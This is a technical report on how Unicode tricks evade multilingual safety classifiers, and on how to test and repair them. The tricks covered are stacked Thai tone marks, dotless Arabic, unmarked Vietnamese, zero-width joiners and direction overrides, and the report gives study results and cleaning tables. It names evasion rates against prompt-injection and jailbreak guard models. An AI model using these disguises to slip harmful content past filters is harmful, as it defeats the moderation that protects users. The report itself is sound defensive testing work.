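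The survey shows that people could read these sentences, but not how much the marks interfered, because the researchers chose the sentences by hand and nobody judged the same sentences without marks.

The result for readers may not carry over to other languages. An English reader ignores a meaningless accent on "house", but a Thai reader uses tone marks to tell words apart. The effect on the software could differ too. If the server's font draws two identical Thai tone marks in the same place, the picture looks the same as it would with one mark, and the defence works. If the font stacks them, the software has to read a shape that probably wasn't in its training data. The tester should therefore find out which font the system uses to make its pictures.

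### Arabic without dots

The dotless Arabic of May 2021 led to an experiment in *Supporting Undotted Arabic with Pre-trained Language Models* (Rom and Bar, 2021). Rom and Bar fine-tuned CAMeLBERT-Mix, an encoder trained on formal, classical and dialect Arabic, to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral and to find names in text. All the training text had its dots.

They then removed the dots from the test texts with a program that replaced each letter with the most similar dotless character for its position in the word. For example, ن became ٮ at the start or in the middle of a word and ں at the end.

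The F1 score fell from 70.55 to 44.86 for sentiment and from 81.39 to 9.16 for names. Rom and Bar attribute the drop to the tokeniser, which had no tokens for characters such as ٮ and replaced words containing them with the placeholder for "unknown". The score for names probably fell further because the model has to label each word separately, while a tweet's sentiment may still be clear from the few words that never had dots.

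They tried three repairs, none of which required training the encoder again.

- **Dotless vocabulary.** They removed the dots from every token in the tokeniser's vocabulary. This made 5,852 of the 30,000 tokens identical to others, so the model could no longer distinguish some words.
- **Extended vocabulary.** They kept the original tokens and added 17,280 dotless versions, each with the same number as the token it came from. The tokeniser could then recognise both spellings.
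- **Restored dots.** They trained a translation model on a collection of 10 million tweets, each paired with its dotless version, and used it to put the dots back before the encoder received the text.

| Test text and repair | Sentiment F1 | Names F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 70.55 | 81.39 |
| Dotless, no repair | 44.86 | 9.16 |
| Dotless, with dotless vocabulary | 64.50 | 72.85 |
| Dotless, with extended vocabulary | 65.03 | 71.68 |
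| Dotless, with restored dots | 68.27 | 67.97 |

Restoring the dots recovered 91% of the loss in sentiment analysis, perhaps because a translation model can use the rest of the sentence to choose between بيت ("house") and بنت ("girl"). An extended vocabulary can't do this because it gives their shared dotless form only one number. For names, the restored text did worst of the three. Rom and Bar suggest that the translation model sometimes wrote words that didn't belong, which does more harm in a task that depends on every word.

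The repairs may work less well on real posts. The same program removed every dot from the text used to train and test the translation model. People often remove only some dots, or combine missing dots with other changes, as in the disguised "blessed Friday". The study also doesn't report scores for ordinary text after each repair. The dotless vocabulary could cause problems with ordinary text, because the tokeniser would no longer recognise many dotted words unless the operator removed their dots too.

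Content filters motivated the experiment, but it measured sentiment and names, not safety classification. We therefore can't infer from the 26-point fall in the sentiment score how many threats a classifier would miss. The cause of the fall also applies to any classifier whose tokeniser replaces unfamiliar characters with a placeholder. A tester can check for this in minutes by running a few dotless words through the tokeniser. If no placeholders appear, the classifier may still fail, but for a different reason.

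### Vietnamese without marks

Vietnamese uses Latin letters with marks for vowels and tones. Without the marks, bàn ("table"), bạn ("friend") and bán ("sell") all become "ban". Many people leave the marks out in casual messages, so unmarked text may be either informal spelling or an attempt at evasion.

*How Well Do Decision Models Transfer to Vietnamese?* (Ha, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026) tested four models that choose from a list of labels without writing text. Removing all marks lowered the average macro-F1 score by 9.5 to 15.5 points, depending on the model. Typing errors lowered it by 2.9 to 4.5 points, and informal abbreviations by about one point or less.

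These averages cover 12 tests, including topic classification, emotion recognition and logical inference. Two of the datasets are relevant to safety. ViHSD contains social media comments labelled for hate speech, and UIT-ViCTSD contains comments labelled for toxicity. The macro-F1 scores below are calculated from the study's original scores and its reported losses.

| Model | ViHSD, with marks | ViHSD, without | UIT-ViCTSD, with marks | UIT-ViCTSD, without |
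|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 59.7 | 43.6 | 70.1 | 61.9 |
| LAYA | 39.0 | 30.5 | 56.4 | 53.6 |
| Quyet | 16.4 | 10.4 | 68.7 | 52.9 |
| GLiNER | 6.2 | 6.2 | 50.9 | 47.1 |

GLiNER's score on ViHSD hardly changed because the model was already useless there, labelling 6,678 of the 6,680 comments as hate with the marks in place. A low number of changed labels can be misleading for the same reason. Across the 12 tests, removing the marks changed 54% of LAYA's labels, 41% of Quyet's and about 20% each of JEV's and GLiNER's, but GLiNER often gave nearly every text the same label.

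JEV is the most informative case because it did well on ordinary text but lost 16 points on hate speech. Macro-F1 doesn't show whether it missed more hateful comments or flagged more harmless ones.

Ha and colleagues conclude that missing marks do far more damage than typing errors, but in ViHSD, removing the marks changed the text by 19.0% of its length, while the typing errors changed it by only 7.2%. JEV lost about 0.85 points for each percent of the text changed by missing marks and about 0.69 for each percent changed by typing errors, so most of the difference between the two losses comes from the amount of text altered.

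The removal program left 8.5% of the ViHSD comments unchanged, compared with 0.1% of the student feedback in another dataset. Some of those comments were probably too short to contain a mark, but others may have been typed without any. If so, the "ordinary" baseline includes some unmarked text, and the effect of removing marks from fully marked comments is slightly larger than measured.

Classifiers fail in different ways on Vietnamese and Arabic here. Vietnamese without its marks is written in ordinary Latin letters, which the tokeniser already recognises, so adding characters to its vocabulary wouldn't help. The model has to infer the intended word from context.

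A result from Polish suggests that the loss can be small. *Baszta* (2026), a study of a Polish safety classifier, reports that removing the marks from 520 prompts lowered macro-F1 only from 0.496 to 0.486. The developers had trained the classifier on text with missing marks. Polish also depends on its marks less than Vietnamese does, and "ksiazka" is easy to recognise as książka ("book"). Removing the marks changed 2.6% of the classifier's decisions, but the classifier makes a separate decision for each harm category, so the share of prompts with at least one changed decision could be higher.

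### The missing test of repeated marks

No published study appears to measure how repeated marks affect a safety classifier in Thai, Arabic or Hebrew. The closest resource for Thai is *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026), a set of hate speech tests. Its Thai tests cover 22 kinds of message but leave out spelling variations, and only its tests in Mandarin and Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English) contain disguised text.

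Their Thai messages would still be a good starting point. Three native speakers labelled each one, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed. A tester could turn them into a matched set by making the versions below of each message, shown on a harmless word.

| Version | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | บ้าน ("house") | Provides the baseline |
| Tone mark typed twice | บ้้าน | Tests the smallest repetition, which could be a typing error |
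| Tone mark typed five times | บ้้้้้าน | Tests a repetition that is unlikely to be accidental |
| Second, different tone mark | บ้่าน | Tests incompatible marks |
| No tone mark | บาน ("bloom") | Tests a missing mark, which here produces another word |
| Last letter repeated | บ้านนน | Shows whether any extra characters have the same effect |

The last version, บ้านนน, is a control. Thai writers often repeat a final letter for emphasis, so a classifier's training data may include many examples. If the classifier misses บ้้าน much more often than บ้านนน, the repeated mark is causing misses, not just the extra length.

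The tester would apply each alteration to one in ten of the syllables that have a tone mark, then to half, then to all. Many Thai syllables have no tone mark, so the results should include the number of marks added. Two more versions would each alter a single word, one the offensive word and the other a neutral word. If the offensive word has no tone mark, the tester can repeat an upper or lower vowel sign instead, but should report those messages separately.

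Readers should see screenshots instead of live text, so that their own phones don't affect the result. One group would see the repeated marks in a font that stacks them, and another would see them in a font that draws them in the same place. The classifier receives the same code points either way, so its miss rate needs measuring only once. The share of messages that people can read may differ between the fonts.

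The tester should also run every version with and without normalisation. Because normalisation keeps repeated marks, the miss rate for บ้้าน should be about the same both times. If it drops sharply with normalisation, the software is probably also making other changes, such as deleting marks.

Other languages need changes to this design. According to *MenakBERT* (2024), a study of software that adds vowel marks to Hebrew, most available Hebrew text has none, and people use them mainly in teaching and religious writing. A Hebrew test should therefore first add correct vowel marks, to check whether the classifier can handle them, and then repeat one. A Hindi test should repeat both a nonspacing vowel sign, such as ◌ु, and one with its own width, such as ◌ी, because a rule based on nonspacing marks would catch only the first. In correctly spelled Khmer and Burmese, one consonant can carry several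 marks, so the tester should count the marks per consonant in ordinary messages before deciding how many are too many.

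## Testing invisible characters inside words

A writer can also split a word with an invisible character. Some languages need such characters for correct spelling, so a tester has to distinguish necessary ones from stray ones.

### What the characters are for

| Kind | Code points | Purpose | Ordinary uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space (ZWSP) | U+200B | Marks a place where a line may break | Khmer, Burmese, Lao and Thai, which don't put spaces between words |
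| Word joiner | U+2060 | Prevents a line break | Typesetting in any language |
| Joiners (ZWNJ and ZWJ) | U+200C, U+200D | Control whether adjacent letters connect | ZWNJ in Persian and Malayalam; ZWJ in Sinhala, Bangla and many emoji |
| Direction controls | U+061C, U+200E–U+200F, U+202A–U+202E, U+2066–U+2069 | Control the order of display when scripts run in opposite directions | Arabic, Hebrew or Urdu with Latin words or numbers |
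| Variation selectors | U+FE00–U+FE0F, U+E0100–U+E01EF | Choose a shape for the preceding character | Emoji, and variant Chinese characters in Japanese names |
| Tag characters | U+E0000–U+E007F | Spell out a region's code after a flag | The flags of England, Scotland and Wales |

None of the four Unicode normalisation forms removes any of these characters. Unicode classes variation selectors as nonspacing marks and the others as format characters, so software that deletes only format characters leaves variation selectors in place.

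Unusual characters can also come from software. Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* that in April 2025 two OpenAI models put narrow no-break spaces, which look like ordinary spaces, in long answers. Some people took them for a hidden watermark, but OpenAI said they were a side effect of training.

### How one insertion changes the tokens

The Hindi word किताब ("book") has five code points. Inserting a zero-width space (ZWSP) after कि adds a sixth code point and three bytes in UTF-8, but the word looks the same. The tokeniser determines what the classifier receives. The table assumes that किताब is normally a single token.

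| What the tokeniser does | Tokens it produces | What the classifier loses |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the character | किताब | Nothing |
| Keeps the character | कि, ZWSP, ताब | The whole-word token |
| Replaces the character with a placeholder | कि, "unknown", ताब | The whole-word token and the identity of the character |
| Replaces the word with a placeholder | "unknown" | The word |
| Drops the word | None | The word, and any sign that something was there |

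Pajola and Conti (2021) measured the difference in *Fall of Giants*, a study of what they call the zero-width attack. They trained small classifiers to label English tweets as positive or negative, then altered the negative words in about 75,000 negative tweets by inserting either one invisible character in the middle of each word or one between every two letters. The table shows how many of the tweets four neural classifiers labelled positive.

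| Units and treatment of unfamiliar ones | Unaltered | One insertion per word | Insertions between all letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, dropped | 5.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Characters, replaced with a placeholder | 7.6% | 12.5% | 21.3% |
| Words, dropped | 6.9% | 37.8% | 37.2% |
| Words, replaced with a placeholder | 6.3% | 37.3% | 36.6% |

One insertion hid a word from the whole-word classifiers, so further insertions made no difference. The character-based classifier with a placeholder got worse as the number of insertions grew. A tester should therefore try both one insertion per word and several.

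If the classifier simply dropped the inserted characters, the error rate in the first row should have stayed at 5.3%, but it did not. The program that altered the tweets also split each one into words and rejoined them, which may have changed the spacing. Running the program without the insertions would have shown whether it did.

Most language models use tokenisers that keep invisible characters, and a large model can partly cope with the resulting tokens. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) put a random variation selector after every character of school mathematics problems, so that "the" became six tokens. In a separate experiment, they split the problems into single characters without adding anything.

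With step-by-step reasoning turned off, Qwen3-30B solved 94.1% of the ordinary problems and 91.4% of those split into characters, but only 43.4% of those with variation selectors. The extra characters reduced its accuracy far more than splitting did. In the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, splitting alone cut accuracy from 58.9% to 24.0%. Many guard models are small, so splitting may affect them more than it affects larger models.

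The score of DeepSeek's reasoning model fell only from 94.4% to 88.5% with one invisible selector after each character, but to 70.6% with three. Qwen3-30B did better on a Chinese version of the problems than on the English one, probably because each Chinese character carries more information. Zhuo and colleagues didn't test Hindi, Arabic or Thai.

These results can't be read directly as miss rates. A mathematics problem may depend on every number in it, while a few legible words may be enough to identify a threat. But someone evading a classifier can alter just the words that matter most.

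### What the 2021 studies found

Pajola and Conti also sent 1,094 hateful English tweets to 12 commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They report that the insertions affected 11 of the services, eight of them strongly. But they counted a service as vulnerable if its scores changed at all. Most of the services performed tasks such as translation or sentiment analysis, and the two that detected toxic or offensive language were among the least affected.

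| Service in 2021 | Median score, unaltered | One insertion per word | Insertions between all letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Perspective | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Microsoft's Content Moderator | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

At a threshold of 0.5, both services would still have caught at least half of the altered tweets. At 0.9, Perspective would have caught at least half of the unaltered tweets but missed at least half of those with one insertion per word. The medians don't give the exact miss rate at either threshold. Microsoft's spelling correction was on and may have repaired some words.

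The most dramatic result came from VADER, a free sentiment tool based on a word list. Its median negativity score for the tweets fell from 0.35 to zero after the insertions. This result is also the least informative, because Pajola and Conti had used VADER to choose which words to alter, so they had hidden exactly the words it looks for.

*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) tested five open models and three commercial services, making up to five alterations to each text. A program searched for the positions where alterations would do the most damage, as in the later *When Vision Fails*. In the invisible-character test, it could insert a zero-width space (ZWSP), zero-width non-joiner (ZWNJ) or zero-width joiner (ZWJ).

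Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's toxicity classifier in a test on 250 toxic English comments. They also had no effect on a BERT model that finds names or on a DistilBERT model that recognises emotions. But they sharply reduced the accuracy of a RoBERTa model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another. In one example, five zero-width spaces cut its confidence in the correct answer from 99.8% to 0.3%.

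Boucher and colleagues think the unaffected models' tokenisers probably ignored the invisible characters. BERT's standard tokeniser does delete format characters, whereas RoBERTa's works with bytes and keeps them. The unaffected models may therefore not have learned to handle altered words.

Direction controls did affect IBM's classifier. They can make text appear in a different order from how it is stored. In one example from the study, a reader sees "Send money to account 1234", but the stored number is 4321, and a translation program translates the stored version. Deleting the controls would not repair the message, because it would leave the remaining characters in the wrong order. Direction controls, look-alike letters and hidden deletions (extra letters followed by backspace characters) reduced the IBM classifier's performance by up to 75%.

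### What newer studies add

There is little evidence on how invisible characters affect guard models. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) tested six detectors of attacks on chatbots. Zero-width characters were among several alterations with average evasion rates between 44% and 76%, though results differed widely between detectors. These rates count every altered attack that a detector missed, including any it would have missed unaltered. The study did not compare languages, and no published study appears to measure the effect of invisible characters on a guard model outside English.

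Insertions can also cause false alarms. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested programs that detect AI-written text. When the researchers put zero-width characters into text written by people, one detector labelled 98.5% of it as AI-written. Removing the characters lowered the rate to 1.0%. A safety classifier may behave differently, so a test needs to include safe messages with the same insertions.

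Whether the characters reach the classifier depends on how the text is transferred. Nemecek and colleagues assume, as a worst case for their watermarks, that copying and pasting removes zero-width characters, but they note that some tools keep them. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that invisible characters arrived intact in altered messages sent by SMS and its successor, RCS, and that the messages looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

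### Why deleting everything damages ordinary text

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another detector of AI-written text, removes every format character and strips combining marks from letters before classification. Both steps are workable for English, but stripping combining marks would delete the virama and several vowel signs in Hindi. Removing format characters also changes correctly spelled words in other languages, as three examples from the Unicode Consortium show.

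| Language | With the joiner | Without it | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian (ZWNJ) | نامه‌ای ("a letter") | نامهای ("names of") | Produces another word |
| Malayalam (ZWNJ) | ദൃക്‌സാക്ഷി ("eyewitness") | ദൃക്സാക്ഷി | Produces an incorrect form |
| Sinhala (ZWJ) | ශ්‍රී ("Sri", as in Sri Lanka) | ශ්රී | Breaks up the joined letters, which readers find unacceptable |

In Sinhala, the zero-width joiner (ZWJ) matters more than the space. "Sri Lanka" is still legible without the space, but removing the ZWJ completely changes how "Sri" looks.

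Joiners are also common. *Structural Stress and Learned Helplessness in Afghanistan* (2026) found a ZWNJ in 38% of the written responses it studied in Dari, the Persian of Afghanistan. A rule that treated every ZWNJ as suspicious would have flagged all of those responses. The study recommends replacing ZWNJ with a space before tokenisation. That would at least keep نامه ("letter") separate from its ending, whereas deleting the ZWNJ would turn "a letter" into "names of".

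Persian speakers often leave out the ZWNJ in ordinary writing. *Mi-ravam* ("I go") is می‌روم in standard spelling, with a ZWNJ, but people may also write می روم with a space or میروم with neither. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) notes that informal spelling varies and that a tokeniser may treat the forms differently, so a classifier needs to handle all three.

Keeping the joiner helps only if the model has learned to use it. *A Comprehensive Approach to Misspelling Correction with BERT and Levenshtein Distance* (2024) reports that ZWNJ can cause difficulties for Persian models trained without it, but that ParsBERT v3.0 handled it well. Nobody appears to have measured how often deleting joiners changes a safety label. The effect may be small where the rest of the sentence makes the meaning clear.

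People who prepare text for training language models already make exceptions when they remove invisible characters. The cleaning program for *Matina* (2025), a large Persian collection, keeps the "half-space", the usual Persian name for ZWNJ. The program for *Institutional Books* (2026), a collection of scanned books, deletes ZWSP but keeps both joiners because they carry meaning. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), a study of instructions hidden in invisible characters, recommends removing tag characters but warns that stripping all zero-width characters can break Indic text. However, removing tag characters turns the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales into plain black flags.

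### Unicode's three rules for joiners

The Unicode Consortium excludes joiners from user names and similar identifiers by default. If a system allows them, three rules limit where they can appear. In the patterns below, an asterisk means zero or more of the preceding item.

**Rule A1** allows a ZWNJ between two letters that would otherwise connect:

`LJ T* ZWNJ RJ`

LJ is a letter that can connect to the next one, RJ is a letter that can connect to the previous one, and T is a character that doesn't affect the connection, such as a short vowel mark. The ZWNJ in نامه‌ای ("a letter") is valid because it stands between ه, which can connect to the next letter, and ا, which can connect to the previous one. A ZWNJ after the first ا of the same word would be invalid because ا never connects to the next letter, so there is no connection to break.

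**Rule A2** allows a ZWNJ after a virama:

`L M* V M₁* ZWNJ M₁* L`

L is any letter, V is a virama, M is a nonspacing mark, and M₁ is a nonspacing mark with a nonzero combining class. In the Malayalam word ദൃക്‌സാക്ഷി, the ZWNJ is valid because it comes after ക and its virama and before the letter സ. It would be invalid after സാ, which ends in a vowel sign instead of a virama.

**Rule B** allows a ZWJ after a virama, unless a vowel sign comes next:

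`L M* V M₁* ZWJ (not followed by D)`

D is a vowel sign that attaches to a consonant. In the Sinhala ශ්‍රී, the ZWJ is valid because it follows ශ and its virama and comes before the letter ර. A ZWJ before the last consonant of ලංකා ("Lanka") is invalid because no virama precedes it.

### Where the rules don't fit messages

The rules are for identifiers, where rejecting an unusual but correct spelling only means someone has to choose another name. A classifier receives whatever people write, and several ordinary uses of invisible characters break the rules.

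The Bangla word র‍্যাম ("RAM") fails rule B because its ZWJ comes before the virama instead of after it. The Unicode Consortium says that more advanced systems can also allow this order, because it usually changes how the word looks. A developer who applied only the three basic rules would delete a joiner that the word needs. Many emoji also fail. The astronaut 👩‍🚀, for example, joins a woman and a rocket with a ZWJ and contains no letter or virama.

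Persian has a less obvious exception. Writers put a ZWNJ before the plural ending ها in words like کتاب‌ها ("books"), and out of habit they may also type one in کار‌ها ("jobs"). There it breaks rule A1 but doesn't change how the word looks, because ر doesn't connect to the next letter. A joiner in a forbidden position is therefore not evidence of evasion.

The rules also allow many joiners that have no visible effect. Tamil normally shows the virama as a dot above the letter and keeps the two consonants separate, so adding a ZWNJ after it changes nothing visible. In பக்கம் ("page"), for example, rule A2 allows a ZWNJ between the two க letters, but the word looks the same with or without it. The Unicode Consortium says that Tamil needs a joiner in only one sequence and that most of the placements the rules allow are visually confusable. It suggests allowing only that sequence.

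The Consortium also describes joiners as "quite rare in practice", so checking them should hardly slow a system down. Joiners may be rare in identifiers, but the Dari study shows that they aren't rare in the ordinary text of at least one language.

### A four-part test

The rules are still useful for sorting test messages. The tester takes safe and unsafe messages from a matched set and makes versions of each with invisible characters in four kinds of position.

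| Part | Harmless example | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Joiner required | نامه‌ای ("a letter") | Keeps the correct joiner, then makes a second version without it |
| Joiner permitted but invisible | பக்‌கம் ("page") | Adds a ZWNJ after the first virama |
| Joiner forbidden | نا‌مه ("letter") | Adds a ZWNJ after ا |
| Other invisible character | कि​ताब ("book") | Adds a ZWSP after कि, then tests each other kind separately |

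Not every language needs all four parts. In Persian, rule A1 allows a ZWNJ only where it separates letters that would otherwise connect, so a permitted ZWNJ normally has a visible effect. Ordinary Thai and Korean words don't use joiners, so those languages need only the last two parts. Bangla words like র‍্যাম belong in the first part even though the basic rules reject them.

Removing a required joiner may change the meaning, so native speakers have to relabel the version without it. If "a letter" becomes "names of" and the message no longer makes sense, a change in the classifier's label isn't necessarily a mistake.

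### Placing the characters

The tester should insert characters between grapheme clusters, not inside them. A zero-width space between क and its vowel sign in किताब could detach the sign, and many devices would then draw it on a dotted circle. The tester should also check how each inserted character displays in the language being tested.

A ZWNJ can visibly change a word in Arabic script. Inserted after the first letter of کتاب ("book"), it produces ک‌تاب, with a visible break. The alteration program in *DetectRL-X* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for detecting AI-written text, inserts ZWSPs, word joiners, ZWJs and ZWNJs on the assumption that they stay hidden in any language. A test that included words like ک‌تاب would partly measure the effect of a visible change.

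Nemecek and colleagues leave the zero-width joiner and the zero-width non-joiner (ZWNJ) out of Arabic-script text and of Indic scripts that form conjuncts, to avoid visibly changing words. That is sensible for a watermark but too cautious for a safety test, because a ZWNJ after ا is invisible and someone could use it to evade a classifier. Comparing images of each word before and after the insertion would show more precisely where these characters are invisible.

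The tester should make a version with the invisible character between two words, in addition to the usual versions that alter only the offensive word or only a neutral one. If this version causes as many misses as the one with the character inside the offensive word, the classifier is reacting to the character itself and not to the break in the word.

Direction controls need two tests of their own. The first adds a simple mark, such as U+200F, which people use to keep punctuation in the right place in Arabic or Hebrew. The second stores some letters in reverse order and uses an override control to display them in the correct order. The Unicode Consortium makes a similar distinction for quoted names in email addresses, allowing the three simple marks but no other direction controls.

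### What each result would mean

| Result | Likely meaning | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| More errors with required joiners than without them | The classifier has seen too little text in standard spelling | Add correctly spelled safe and unsafe messages to its training data |
| No labels change in any part, and نامه‌ای and نامهای produce the same tokens | The software deletes joiners before the model receives the text | Test pairs of words that differ only in a joiner |
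| More misses with permitted but invisible joiners, but not with forbidden ones | The software applies Unicode's rules without adapting them to the language | Make a list of the joiners that the language really needs |
| More misses with both permitted and forbidden joiners | The software doesn't check where joiners appear | Test whether removing only the invisible joiners restores detection |
| More misses only with other invisible characters | The software handles joiners but not every other kind | Find out which kinds cause the misses |
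| More false alarms on safe messages with forbidden joiners | The classifier treats stray joiners as a sign of harm | Test ordinary Persian messages with words like کار‌ها |

A tester who can't examine the tokens can compare the scores for pairs like نامه‌ای and نامهای. If the two scores match to several decimal places in many such pairs, that suggests the software deletes the joiner. Matching labels don't show this, because a model that receives two different words may still label both safe.

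## Repairing the classifier by cleaning text and by training

Developers can repair a classifier by cleaning each message before classification, or by training the classifier on altered messages so that it recognises them without cleaning. Cleaning is quick to add and needs no new labels, but a rule that repairs text in one language can damage it in another.

### What each cleaning step repairs and damages

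| Step | What it repairs | What it leaves | What it damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFC | Different encodings of one character, such as 각 stored as three letters | Every deliberate disguise covered so far | Very little, though it moves the Arabic shadda after its vowel |
| NFKC | Also full-width and circled letters, and joined Arabic forms such as ﻻ | Joiners, repeated marks, Cyrillic look-alikes | Thai ำ, Korean ㅋㅋㅋ, superscripts (m² becomes m2) |
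| Replacing look-alikes with Latin letters | "Scоpe" with a Cyrillic о | Look-alikes within one script, such as घ and ध | Russian and other Cyrillic languages, Greek |
| Removing all invisible characters | Words split by a zero-width space | Letters stored in reverse order | Persian, Sinhala, Malayalam, some Bangla words, many emoji |
| Limiting repeated marks | ที่่ with two tone marks | Missing marks, or a single wrong one | Little, unless the limit is too low for scripts such as Khmer or Burmese |
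| Stripping all nonspacing marks | Any number of added accents or Arabic vowels | Repeated Hindi vowel signs that have their own width | Hindi, Bangla, Tamil, Thai, Vietnamese |
| Converting romanised text to native script | "Kitab" for किताब | Words with unusual spellings | English words and names in mixed messages |

NFKC is a common choice and undoes some disguises, but it also changes some ordinary text. The Thai vowel ำ, as in ทำ ("do"), becomes two code points, and the letters in ㅋㅋㅋ, the usual way to type laughter in Korean, become different characters meant for building syllables. These changes matter only if the developers didn't also apply NFKC to the training text, because the classifier then receives common words in an encoding that was rare in its training text.

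Converting romanised text into native script is the least predictable step because the program has to guess which word the writer meant. In a Hindi message, "main" could be मैं ("I") or the English word "main".

### What tokenisers do by default

Some tokenisers clean text before splitting it, so a developer may be using one of these steps without having chosen it. SentencePiece, a widely used program for building tokenisers, applies NFKC with extra rules for spaces by default, and saves the setting in the model file. Cleaning is optional in another common toolkit, published by the company Hugging Face, according to its *Components* page.

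The toolkit's cleaning program for BERT models is riskier. By default, it converts text to lower case and strips accents, according to Hugging Face's *Normalizers* page. In Hindi, these "accents" include several vowel signs and the virama.

Splitting rules can break up words even without any cleaning. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) notes that the rule in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, treats combining marks as non-letters and splits words at them. It cuts हिन्दी into six pieces, and no later merge can join them. Similar rules may be another reason some tokenisers leave so many Hindi vowel signs as separate tokens. Cleaning can't repair this, so the developer would need a different tokeniser and a model trained with it.

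A tester can find out what a tokeniser does by running a few pairs through it.

| Pair | What identical tokens suggest |
|---|---|
| 각 as one code point and as three | The tokeniser applies NFC or another normalisation form |
| ﻻ as one character and لا as two | It applies NFKC or NFKD |
| फूल ("flower") and फल ("fruit") | It strips nonspacing marks |
| نامه‌ای ("a letter") and نامهای ("names of") | It removes joiners |

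The test is inconclusive if फूल and फल both become the placeholder for "unknown". If they produce the same real tokens, the model has never been able to tell them apart, and the developer has to change the setting and retrain the model.

Stripping vowel marks from Arabic and Hebrew shortens the input and loses little, because most everyday text in those languages has no vowel marks. *Don't Touch My Diacritics* (2024) reports that three common tokenisers needed two to four times as many tokens for text in these languages with the marks as without them. It argues against extending this treatment to every language, since many scripts normally include their marks.

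### Six alterations in Polish

Tests of *Baszta*, the Polish safety classifier, covered missing marks and five other alterations, each with and without cleaning. The cleaning program replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes with Latin letters, closes gaps between letters, shortens runs of repeated letters and turns digits back into letters. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers alone. On unaltered prompts, the classifier's macro-F1 was 0.496.

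| Alteration | Macro-F1, not cleaned | Macro-F1, cleaned | Decisions changed, not cleaned | Decisions changed, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Digits for letters | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Spaces inside words | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Marks removed | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
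| Several at once | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| **Mean** | 0.405 | 0.473 | 8.7% | 3.0% |

Cleaning recovered 6.9 of the roughly 9 points lost on average. It made no difference to prompts without marks, because the developers chose not to restore them. Guessing the missing marks could introduce errors, and the classifier already performed well without them.

These results are probably better than an operator would get in practice. The developers acknowledge that their program reverses alterations they made themselves, and that they had used three of the six alterations in training. All 520 prompts were harmful, so the test doesn't measure whether cleaning causes false alarms. Baszta already raises many false alarms. At similar settings, it flagged between 11% and 86% of the negative examples in four other Polish test sets, although many examples in the worst set contained swearing.

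A rule that shortens repeated letters also needs adapting to each language. Shortening every double letter would turn the Arabic ممتاز ("excellent") into متاز, which isn't a word.

Cleaning can help little when people know its rules, as an older experiment shows. Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov (2022), in *Adversarial Text Normalization*, tested a cleaning program from Meta on five English hate speech classifiers. Cleaning raised the classifiers' scores by as much as 49 points on a test set where software had inserted zero-width characters. The researchers then asked security specialists to write disguised messages, and gave them the program's code halfway through. Cleaning raised the average score on the resulting 98 messages only from 39.5% to 41.3%, largely because many of the disguises were misspellings or substitutions that the program didn't cover. The researchers recommend combining cleaning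 with further training.

### Cleaning the training data

*DeBERTa-ConPara*, the October 2026 study of an English detector of AI-written text, tested whether to clean training data in the same way as incoming messages. It trained one model on cleaned text and another on text as collected, then gave each model test texts with and without cleaning. The table shows the share of AI-written texts that each model detected at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms.

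| Training text | Test text | Detected, all test texts | Detected, unaltered texts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | Not cleaned | 79.5% | 95.3% |
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 94.5% | 95.4% |
| As collected | Not cleaned | 93.8% | 97.2% |
| As collected | Cleaned | 96.6% | 97.0% |

One source of training data contained the same articles in many altered versions. Cleaning turned the versions with look-alikes, zero-width spaces or extra spaces back into the originals, and the researchers' software then deleted them as duplicates. This removed about 35% of the texts from that source, including every example of those three alterations. The model trained on the cleaned data detected only 11% of texts with look-alikes and 1% of those with zero-width spaces when the test texts were not cleaned. The model trained on uncleaned data detected 86% and 74%, and cleaning the test texts raised both figures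 to 97%.

The researchers conclude that developers should clean incoming text but not training text. Their evidence is stronger for cleaning incoming text. The two rows for each kind of training text come from the same trained model, so the gains of 15.0 and 2.8 points must come from cleaning the incoming text. When both models received cleaned text, they differed by only 2 points, less than the difference of almost 11 points among three training runs of one configuration. The clearest mistake is to train on cleaned text and then classify uncleaned text.

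Altered examples are still worth keeping in the training data because no cleaning program catches every disguise. Training on disguised text also worked well for one of the Korean classifiers in the KOTOX study.

### Why an English cleaning program damages Hindi and Persian

The cleaning program in the detector study replaces look-alikes with Latin letters, simplifies punctuation, decomposes characters and strips nonspacing marks, removes all format characters, and shortens runs of spaces. Cleaning barely changed the results on two English test sets without disguised text. The table shows what the same steps do to ordinary words in other languages.

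| Language | Before | After | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | फूल ("flower") | फल ("fruit") | The long u is a nonspacing mark |
| Persian | نامه‌ای ("a letter") | نامهای ("names of") | The ZWNJ is a format character |
| Persian | آب ("water") | اب, a misspelling | Decomposition separates the sign above the first letter |
| Thai | ทำ ("do") | ทา ("apply", as with paint) | Decomposition splits the vowel and produces a nonspacing mark |
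| Bangla | র‍্যাম ("RAM") | রযাম, a misspelling | The virama and the joiner both disappear |

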